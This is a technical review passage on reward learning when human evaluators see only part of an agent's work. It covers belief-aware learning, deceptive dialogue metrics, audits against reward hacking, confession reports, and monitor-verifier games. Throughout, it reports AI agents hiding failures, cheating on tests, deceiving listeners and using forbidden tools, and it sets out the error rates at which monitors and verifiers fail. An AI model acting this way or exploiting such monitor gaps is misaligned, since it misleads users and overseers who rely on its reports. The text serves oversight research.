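A human belief model has two main parts. The ontology gives each trajectory a list of numbers, which are the true strengths of its features. The feature belief function gives each observation a similar list, but with the strengths that the evaluator believes in. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the true strengths, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the believed ones, then

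G = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

G_obs = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂ + …

The weights w represent how much the evaluator values each feature, and they are the same in both formulas. A learner can therefore use the second formula to infer the weights from the evaluator's feedback, then put them into the first to score what the agent really did.

The earlier theory is a special case in which the features are the states of the environment. The true strength of a state is then the number of times the agent visits it, the believed strength is the number of visits the evaluator expects, and the weights are the state rewards. The practical gain comes from choosing far fewer features than there are states.

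As with the belief matrix, some ambiguity can remain, because a change in the weights may alter the true return of some trajectory without changing any observation return. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if this can't happen. A complete model can still have few features.

Theorem 2.11 shows that completeness holds if every trajectory's list of true feature strengths is a linear combination of the lists that the observations lead the evaluator to believe. The same combination of observation returns then equals the trajectory's return. If the feature weights can take any values, the condition is also necessary, because when a trajectory's list is not such a combination, some change in the feature weights alters its return without affecting any feedback.

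The evaluator can misjudge some trajectories, or never see them, as long as their judgements of other trajectories provide the missing information.

### Four stories and a missed vulnerability

One of the paper's examples is about inferring a child's tastes from four rated stories. Suppose the child cares about dragons, jokes and sadness, and hears each story in full, so the child's beliefs about how strongly each feature is present are correct.

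| Story | Dragons | Jokes | Sadness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second story differs from the first only in its jokes, which must be worth 2. The third adds another unit of dragons, worth 3. That leaves 1 point of the first story's rating, which the child presumably gives to any story. The fourth rating then implies that sadness is worth −4.

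The learner can now score stories the child has never heard. A story with dragons at 1, jokes at 2 and sadness at 1 has a return of 1 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 4. The theorem gives the same answer more directly. The new story's features equal those of the third story plus the fourth minus the first, so its return is 9 + (−1) − 4 = 4.

In another example, a reviewer rates code and misses a security vulnerability. Suppose each useful function in a program is worth 4 and each vulnerability −10.

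| Program | Useful functions | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities the reviewer notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | −6 |

The learner can infer from the first two programs that a function is worth 4, but it learns nothing about vulnerabilities, because the reviewer didn't believe that either program had one. A weight of +5 on vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as −10, and an agent trained with +5 would add vulnerabilities on purpose. With this weight, a belief-aware learner would give the second program 13, a larger error than naive learning would make by giving it the 8 it appears to be worth.

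The reviewer notices the vulnerability in the third program and rates the program −6, so a vulnerability must be worth −10. The second program is therefore worth 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, even though the reviewer never notices its vulnerability and rates it 8.

This correction requires the learner to detect the vulnerability itself and to account for the fact that the reviewer missed it. If the learner had only the first two programs and assumed that the reviewer had noticed the vulnerability, it would infer that the reviewer didn't mind vulnerabilities, because the second program got full marks for its functions.

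As in the NumPy task, small errors in the assumed beliefs can make the result wrong. If the reviewer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the third program has a vulnerability, and so rates it 3, a learner that assumes the reviewer's estimate is 5% infers that a vulnerability is worth −20.

Both examples also assume that the value of a feature doesn't depend on the rest of the trajectory. A vulnerability in a payment system is worse than one in a toy program, so a realistic model would need separate features for the two cases.

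### A richer model than the evaluator's own

Nobody is likely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a learner can instead use a model rich enough to include the true one. A model covers the evaluator's belief model if, for any values the evaluator might have, some set of its weights gives the same true returns and the same observation returns.

Suppose the reviewer has one concept of vulnerability, but the learner distinguishes flaws that outsiders can exploit from flaws that only staff can exploit. The learner's model covers the reviewer's, because it can give both kinds a weight of −10. However, a learner with a single vulnerability feature could not represent a reviewer who considered outside attacks far worse than inside ones.

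By Theorem 3.2, the feedback leads to the true return if the learner's model covers the evaluator's and is also complete, even though the learner never identifies the evaluator's features. Completeness is harder to achieve in a richer model, because the feedback must determine a weight for each extra feature. Suppose the flaw that the reviewer notices in the third program is one that outsiders can exploit. The feedback then fixes the weight for that kind of flaw at −10 but leaves the weight for the other kind undetermined. If the missed flaw in the second program is of the other kind, the original ambiguity remains, and the learner needs another example with a flaw of that kind that the reviewer notices.

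Theorem 3.5 connects covering to linear translations between sets of concepts. In the example, the translation is

vulnerability = outsider flaw + staff flaw

If the same rule converts both the true strengths and the believed strengths, any weight the reviewer attaches to vulnerability carries over to the two narrower features, and the richer model covers the reviewer's. The converse also holds when every set of weights is allowed. If a reviewer cares about only one concept, the richer model can cover the reviewer's only if it has weights that reproduce that concept's strength in every case, and those weights are a linear formula for the concept.

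A weighted sum of features can fail when the reviewer cares about a combination of them. If the reviewer minds a vulnerability only when the program is connected to the internet, the relevant quantity is the product of two features, and no weighted sum of the two matches it in all four cases. The learner would have to include the combination as a separate feature.

### Taking the features from a foundation model

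Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. They convert their input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which seem to contain many of the concepts people use. Lang and Forré propose using these representations as the features of a covering model, so that nobody has to specify the features by hand.

The learner would need two representations of each run, one of what happened and one of what the evaluator believes after seeing the observation. It would fit the weights to the evaluator's feedback using the representation of the evaluator's beliefs, then score the agent's behaviour by applying the same weights to the representation of what happened.

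Sparse autoencoders give some reason to hope that the linear translation in Theorem 3.5 exists. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate a model's internal representation as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to concepts people recognise. The translation exists if a weighted sum of internal features can reproduce whatever the evaluator cares about. But the autoencoder's reconstruction isn't exact, and its features could leave out the one that matters for a particular task, even if many of them are recognisable.

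The beliefs look harder to obtain than the features. A capable model may detect a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. If the learner uses the model's assessment of the code instead of the reviewer's, it wrongly concludes from the first two programs that vulnerabilities are harmless, as described above. The model therefore has to simulate the beliefs of someone with less information than it has.

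Even an accurate simulation might not be enough. A model could understand both "this code has a vulnerability" and "the reviewer thinks this code has a vulnerability" but represent them with different internal features. The learner fits its weights to beliefs and then applies them to facts, so both have to use the same features.

A larger representation makes the weights harder to determine. If it has 4,000 numbers, the feedback may need to include up to 4,000 independent combinations of beliefs to determine every weight. Developers could prefer small weights or only a few nonzero ones, but then the weights they get depend partly on that preference. Training an agent on the resulting score would also favour any behaviour that the foundation model represents wrongly, including behaviour that no one has rated.

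Empirical tests of the proposal are hard to find. Researchers could test it directly by planting flaws in programs, recording which flaws reviewers notice, and fitting the weights to the reviewers' ratings. Experts who know about all the flaws could then check whether the learned scores rank new programs better than naive learning does.

### Measuring how far a listener has been misled

Researchers have made more practical progress where the relevant facts are few and known in advance. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations between a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who doesn't. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the buyer has five facts to learn, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. In the other three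 tasks, the speaker gives nutrition advice, asks for a charitable donation or bargains over a set of items.

Their formal model of the listener is simple. When the speaker makes a claim about a fact, the listener assumes it is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the buyer initially thinks a garage is 20% likely and ε is 0.1, the seller's claim that there is one raises this to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

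The rule applies only to claims, so this listener learns nothing from silence. The evaluator in the CUDA task, however, wonders whether something failed when the log is silent.

In the experiments, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues then calculate belief misalignment:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of speaker's turns

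The distance is the sum of the differences between belief and truth over all the facts. If a buyer is wrong about three facts at the start and two after four turns from the seller, the score is −0.25. A positive score means the conversation left the buyer further from the truth.

Twenty people rated how deceptive the speakers were in 60 conversations. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, whether or not they became more accurate, and 0.67 for the share of turns that an AI judge considered deceptive. With only 60 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment may not really be better than the next best measure.

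One advantage of the measure is that it can register misleading omissions, but the paper's example doesn't support the explanation given for it. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen and never mentions that the charity has helped fewer than 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the misalignment score of 0.25 to the donor's overly optimistic view. But the donor believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, and an unchanged belief adds nothing to the score. The score rose because the donor came to believe, falsely, that administrative costs were high and that no kitchen was planned. Both beliefs made the charity look worse than it was. Because the conversation was almost entirely about the kitchen, the second belief also suggests that the estimates of the donor's beliefs are noisy.

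Belief misalignment differs from overestimation error because it adds up mistakes in both directions and gives every fact the same weight. A lie about the backyard counts as much as one about the garage, even if the buyer cares only about the garage. Converting the score into the theory's terms would require the weights w, which a reward learner is trying to find.

### Training a seller to leave buyers better informed

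Abdulhai and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests. No speaker in this comparison was told to deceive. The tables below show scores rescaled from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean greater misalignment.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after tuning | Llama-3.1-70B, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
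| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Misalignment rose only in the house task. The paper's text describes bargaining as another task where tuned models often become more deceptive, but neither of these pairs shows an increase there. The increase in the house task is consistent with tuning that makes a model better at pursuing a sale. This result doesn't test deceptive inflation, because nobody measured how the people who provided the tuning data would have judged these conversations.

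They then trained the smaller model on whole conversations about the house, with 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and 2,400 for testing. This lets the reward depend on an impression that builds up over several turns. Some versions rewarded success at the task, some penalised belief misalignment and some did both.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
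| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned and told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, instruction-tuned and told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, imitating a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, KTO for both aims | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

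The seller trained with the PPO algorithm scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's score. This is a large improvement, but the percentage depends on where the rescaled measure puts zero. If 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores, then 0.5 means that the buyer ended up no better or worse informed, and 0.11 means that the trained seller was actively correcting buyers' mistakes.

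Abdulhai and colleagues write that the gain came without a significant sacrifice in task performance, although the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Some loss would be natural, since the house never fully matches what the buyer wants and an honest seller should sometimes fail to arrange a viewing. But honesty may not have caused this drop, because the KTO seller trained only for task reward also scored 0.40, and the seller that imitated filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 while keeping its task reward at 0.52.

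The same measure served as both the training reward and the test, so a seller could also have scored well by learning to influence the AI's estimate of the buyer's beliefs without informing a real buyer any better. People's ratings of the trained seller's conversations would be a more independent check.

The method also solves a different problem from the one in Lang and Forré's theory. The trainer already knows the facts and wants the listener to believe them, so it can penalise the gap between belief and fact directly, without inferring what the listener values. This discourages overestimation, but it could also encourage a seller to spend time correcting beliefs that don't matter to the buyer. That would resemble overjustification if it kept the seller from doing something more useful.

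### Beliefs that someone has to specify

Other models of the evaluator's choices include different kinds of belief. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for what annotators know and how well they can judge an answer. Dandekar and colleagues start from a model in which people judge an action by what an optimal agent could achieve afterwards, and replace the optimal agent with the one the evaluator imagines.

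Li and colleagues object that methods based on evaluators' beliefs, including the belief-aware learning of Lang and colleagues and the dialogue experiments, require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to the free-form work that agents do. They train a monitor instead. Their objection clearly applies to the house task, where the researchers chose five yes-or-no facts, knew the answer to each, and kept the facts independent to make deception easier to evaluate. In a real sale, such facts can be related, so a true statement that the house has many bathrooms could mislead a buyer into thinking it has many bedrooms too.

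A coding agent can go wrong in ways nobody thought to list. If the learner in the earlier example had no feature for vulnerabilities, it would value the second program at 8, as naive learning does. An evaluator who already knew which hidden faults to include could often check for them directly.

The objection is weaker against the foundation-model proposal, which is meant to supply the features without a list. But that proposal still depends on knowing what evaluators believe, and a model's guess about what a reviewer noticed could be wrong. Developers could check these guesses by asking reviewers to write down every problem they found in a sample of programs. This would show which visible faults the reviewers had missed, but not how much they suspected about the parts they couldn't see.

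## Showing evaluators more instead of modelling their beliefs

Instead of modelling what evaluators believe happened, a developer could show them more of each run. If evaluators saw every run in full, both errors would be zero and naive reward learning would choose the best policy. However, reviewing long runs in full takes a lot of work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 transcripts in which AI research agents cheat on their tasks. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands that involve cheating is one. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of the commands would usually miss a single bad one. The researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the transcripts, so natural cases may differ.

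Cheaper remedies give evaluators part of this information, and they differ in which of the two errors they lower.

### A few full inspections among many partial ones

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing full inspections, which take more effort, with easier partial ones. How much this helps depends on how the learner uses the answers. In the CUDA task with p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, evaluators who read only the log prefer a hidden failure to a logged one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for evaluators who see everything. A naive learner that pools their answers scores the hidden failure higher until about 62% of the comparisons come from full inspections.

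A learner needs far fewer full inspections if its data identify which answers came from them. Belief-aware learning left two ambiguities in this task, one between the two kinds of success and one between stopping and a hidden failure. Full inspection of two pairs would settle both. One pair compares the two kinds of success, and the other compares a hidden failure with a logged one. Evaluators would need to judge each pair only often enough to show how strongly they prefer one side.

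Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the best mix of cheap and accurate labels for a simpler problem. They trained a language model to classify answers as right or wrong, first on labels from a much smaller model, at a notional $0.10 each, and then on accurate labels, at a notional $1 each.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels |
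|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 135 accurate labels and 1,200 cheap ones, so slightly more than half of the money is spent on accurate labels.

These proportions may not hold when training an agent. The small model's mistakes stay the same whatever the larger model learns, whereas an agent trained on partial observations moves towards the behaviour that evaluators overrate. Mallen and Belrose warn that reinforcement learning may bring further difficulties.

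*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reinforcement learning case. An easy-to-run check, such as a few unit tests, scores every answer, and a stronger check can audit only some of the answers that pass. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer in eight passes, it beats the average by 0.875. If seven pass, each beats it by only 0.125. A false pass therefore does the most damage in a group with few passes, so the method audits those groups first.

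The reward for a false pass also matters. If the audit lowers it from 1 to 0, the same as for a failure, then a group whose only passes were false has equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from it. Lowering it to −1 makes training push away from false passes as strongly as it would have pushed towards them. In two coding environments, this method brought cheating close to zero with 28% of the labels that a full audit needs, while random audits with the same penalty and budget did not.

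Some large-scale training already includes audits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a grader that sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, but this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

An audit that covers only answers that passed the initial check reduces overestimation but not underestimation. Good work that the check rejected stays rejected, so an agent still has a reason to put effort into looking good on that check.

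Sometimes nobody can inspect a whole answer, but specialists can rule out parts of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses labels that name one wrong option without giving the right one. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the excluded option on about 10% of questions, so multiplying that share by three recovers its error rate. Such labels can give an unbiased estimate of a system's average performance, even though most of them don't settle whether a particular answer was right.

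### Judging after the outcome

Evaluators can also learn what happened by waiting. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compares feedback given at the end of a conversation with feedback given after the evaluator has seen its consequences. In the main task, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot knows the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying a suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable product's.

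Another language model simulates the customer's decision, the outcome and the rating, because waiting for real purchases would be slow and letting people make bad ones to train the chatbot would be hard to justify. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. If the chatbot falsely promises a feature, the customer may buy the product, but the feature will still be missing when the customer rates the service.

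The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

If we treat the first rating as the observation return and the second as the true return, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback looked about 1.1 points better than it was. The other chatbot's two ratings were almost equal. People who rated the two chatbots at the end of the conversation could hardly have told which one served them better.

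Hindsight did less to correct underestimation. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who had wrongly dismissed good advice never found out. Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. The chatbot can't improve them through persuasion, but it could still learn to recommend products that the simulation consistently overrates.

How much an outcome reveals depends on the task. If evaluators in the Python task try to use NumPy before they judge a run, they can tell a quiet installation from no installation and correctly value them at 6 and 1. With a success chance of 0.5 and r = 1, the quiet installation has a J_obs of 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose one and 1 for stopping. Training then chooses the quiet installation, which is the best policy, so a quick test removes both faults.

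The same test would achieve nothing in the CUDA task. A successful installation always appears in the log, so evaluators who see a silent log already know that CUDA is missing. They need to know whether a failed attempt left damage behind, and such damage may take much longer to appear.

### Asking the agent what it did

The agent often knows what the evaluator can't see, so Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the agent about whatever matters to the reward. This could avoid the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but it requires a way to read the agent's beliefs and translate them into human concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge and illustrated it with the example of a diamond in a vault.

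The hard part is training the agent to answer. Suppose developers train the CUDA agent to say whether an installation failed, using runs where the log shows whether it did. An agent that reports what it knows gets every answer right, but so does an agent that reports what a reader of the log would conclude. Their answers differ only when the log hides a failure, and the developers have no checked answers for those runs. More examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two agents, just as more comparisons can't remove an ambiguity in the reward.

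*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to make honesty the easier option for models. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate report on whether it met each requirement. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in the report lowers its reward for the task.

Their argument compares the chances of success. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so training favours cheating. A false report might also fool the judge half the time, but an admission is easy to check because the judge knows where to look. If the judge confirms more than half of honest admissions, honesty earns more reward.

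In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weak model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the reports. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting when an answer broke the rules, but the accuracy of the reports rose to nearly 100%.

The reports were less reliable when the model failed because it was genuinely confused. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly only the questions it is asked, and that a confession comes too late to prevent the behaviour. In the theory, training still favours hiding failures because the confession is rewarded separately and doesn't change the task reward. A user who reads an honest confession no longer overrates a hidden CUDA failure, but the task reward is still −2 for a hidden failure and −4 for a logged one. If developers used the confession to correct the task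 reward, admitting the failure would reduce the agent's reward by 3, and the argument for honesty would hold only if the confession reward were large enough to make up for that loss.

A trustworthy report could also reduce overjustification, because an agent that could state that NumPy was installed would not need the verbose log. However, the case for confessions depends on admissions of failure being easy to verify. Someone would have to check a report of success, because an agent that skipped NumPy could also state that it was installed.

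### A monitor whose claims are checked

Li and colleagues, who trained the search and shopping agents described earlier, propose a game between an agent and a monitor. The agent acts and receives the usual reward for how its work looks. The monitor then reads the whole trajectory and either accuses the agent of something specific or reports no problem. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's output and, in the ideal case, gives it c points for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no problem and −c for anything else. The agent loses λ times the monitor's score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

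At equilibrium, the monitor gives the best possible response to every trajectory, and the agent chooses its policy knowing this. Li and colleagues call the agent faithful if none of its runs contains deception that a perfect verifier would confirm. They prove that with such a verifier, every equilibrium is faithful if some optimal policy is faithful and every unfaithful policy satisfies

λ × (average verified score for deception) > deceptive advantage

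A policy's deceptive advantage is how much more evaluators overrate it, on balance, than they overrate the optimal policy. The proof compares an unfaithful policy with the faithful optimal one. The unfaithful policy has no more true return, so only its deceptive advantage can raise its score above the optimal policy's, and the penalty lowers that score. If the penalty exceeds the advantage, the unfaithful policy scores lower than the optimal one.

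In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, the hiding policy has a deceptive advantage of 1.5. Half of its runs contain a hidden failure, so with c at 1 the average penalty is 0.5 × λ, and the condition requires λ above 3. The honest policy actually wins if λ is above 2, because hiding errors also lowers true return by 0.5, which the condition leaves out.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let ε be the largest error in the verifier's average score for any input. A correct response from the monitor should score at least c more than an incorrect one. Errors can lower the correct response's score by up to ε and raise the incorrect one's by the same amount, so the correct response still scores higher if ε is less than c/2. The penalty condition also becomes stricter, because the verifier may wrongly penalise a faithful agent by up to ε.

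To keep errors small, the monitor has to quote the behaviour it flags, quote the evidence, and explain the connection in one sentence. A program checks that the quotations are real, and a language model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. With Qwen3-8B as the verifier, this process rejected 9% of valid claims and approved 2% of invalid ones. With Gemma-3-4B, it rejected 24% and approved 7%. A wrong verdict moves the score from one end of the scale to the other, so Li and colleagues' estimate of ε is twice the larger error rate. The limit of c/2 therefore corresponds to an error rate of 25%, and Gemma's 24% is just below it.

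Removing either safeguard led the search agent to use the forbidden source almost every time, since an agent that risks a penalty whatever it does has little reason to follow the rules. Without the check on quotations, the verifier approved 51% of invalid claims. Without the reasoning step, it rejected 87% of valid claims, and the agent was rarely penalised for breaking the rules.

During training, the monitor learns faster than the agent so that it can keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. The next table compares the game's results with the best result from any other method or from the model before training. "Within the rules" means without using the forbidden tools.

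| Agent | Role-playing: deceptive answers | Search: correct within the rules | Shopping: successful within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% → 6% | 21% → 38% | 17% → 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% → 9% | 28% → 47% | 16% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 7% | 38% → 47% | 81% → 86% |
| Qwen3-8B with a weaker monitor | 18% → 6% | 38% → 48% | 81% → 85% |

The gains are large, but training the monitor was not always essential. The 81% in shopping comes from the same system with an untrained monitor, and the margins of error are 7 to 8 points. But in role-playing, the same Qwen3-8B agent deceived the user in 97% of answers with an untrained monitor and in 7% with a trained one.

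The weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the final agents behaved about equally well. This is encouraging for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, although the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent. The experiment shows that a small model can find the evidence when a larger one checks it.

### What the guarantee rests on

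The theorem limits the verifier's worst-case error, but the measured error rates are averages. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time overall could be wrong every time about one kind of deception. The theorem also assumes that the monitor finds the best accusation in every case. Li and colleagues prove that their training method converges to an equilibrium under standard but strong assumptions, and say that achieving this in practice remains an open problem.

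The evidence also has to be in the trajectory. In the search and shopping tasks, the instructions say which tools are forbidden and the trajectory shows every use of them. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a harder case, in which a language model had to decide from the task, the trajectory and the result whether an agent had cheated. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly accused 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The paper concludes that reliable detection also needs records such as the grader's source code and evidence of how the reward came about.

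Finally, a faithful agent can still perform poorly. In the Python task with a trusting evaluator, the agent that skips NumPy leaves an accurate log, so a monitor that looks for deception in the trajectory may find none. The agent is then not penalised, and training still favours stopping.

### How a cure for inflation can worsen overjustification

More suspicious evaluators and harsher penalties both discourage hidden failures. They can also make an agent give up more value to avoid being misread.

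Suspicion was still useful in the earlier examples, which had no monitor, but adding one changes this. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, r is 1, and the penalty is large enough that the agent gains nothing by hiding. The agent can stop after the driver, which appears to the evaluator to have a return of 1 − 6 × p_H, or try the installation in plain view, which appears to have a return of −2.5. It stops if p_H is below about 0.58. The table shows the agent's choice, with J in brackets.

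| | p_H = 0.5 | p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Hides errors (−3.4) | Tries CUDA, logs errors (−2.5) |
| Monitor and penalty | Stops (1) | Tries CUDA, logs errors (−2.5) |

The monitor yields a gain of 4.4 with the less suspicious evaluator and none with the more suspicious one, who leads the agent to attempt an installation that is bound to fail, with or without the monitor. Evaluators who know that the monitor works would have good reason to be less suspicious. But the penalty must account for this drop in suspicion, because an evaluator with no suspicion overrates a hidden failure by 6 instead of 3.

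False accusations have a similar effect to suspicion. Suppose evaluators value a quiet NumPy installation correctly, but the monitor mistakes the silence for concealment in a share f of successful runs, and the verifier gives the accusation a full score of 1. The verbose log prevents this but lowers the return by r. The agent therefore writes the verbose log if

λ × f > r

With r at 1 and λ at 10, a false accusation rate just above 10% is enough to make the agent turn to verbose logs. Doubling λ halves that threshold, so a developer who raises λ to make up for missed deception also has to make fewer false accusations. If 2% of honest runs led to a penalty, λ could be as high as 50 before the agent switched. At the 62.5% rate that *BenchShield* found, any λ above 1.6 would be too high.

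There is little direct evidence on whether trained agents respond in this way. Li and colleagues observe that a strict fixed monitor suppresses task learning. In an extreme case, a Gemma agent trained with one of their comparison methods, in which the agent judges its own reasoning, never used the forbidden source but answered no questions correctly, down from 16% before training. This is a loss of value without overjustification, because the reward in this task never underrates a correct answer. The method also began with different training from the others, so the penalty may not have caused the loss.

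To test for the trade-off, researchers could give an agent the option to document its work at a penalty, then measure how often it does so as the penalty rises.
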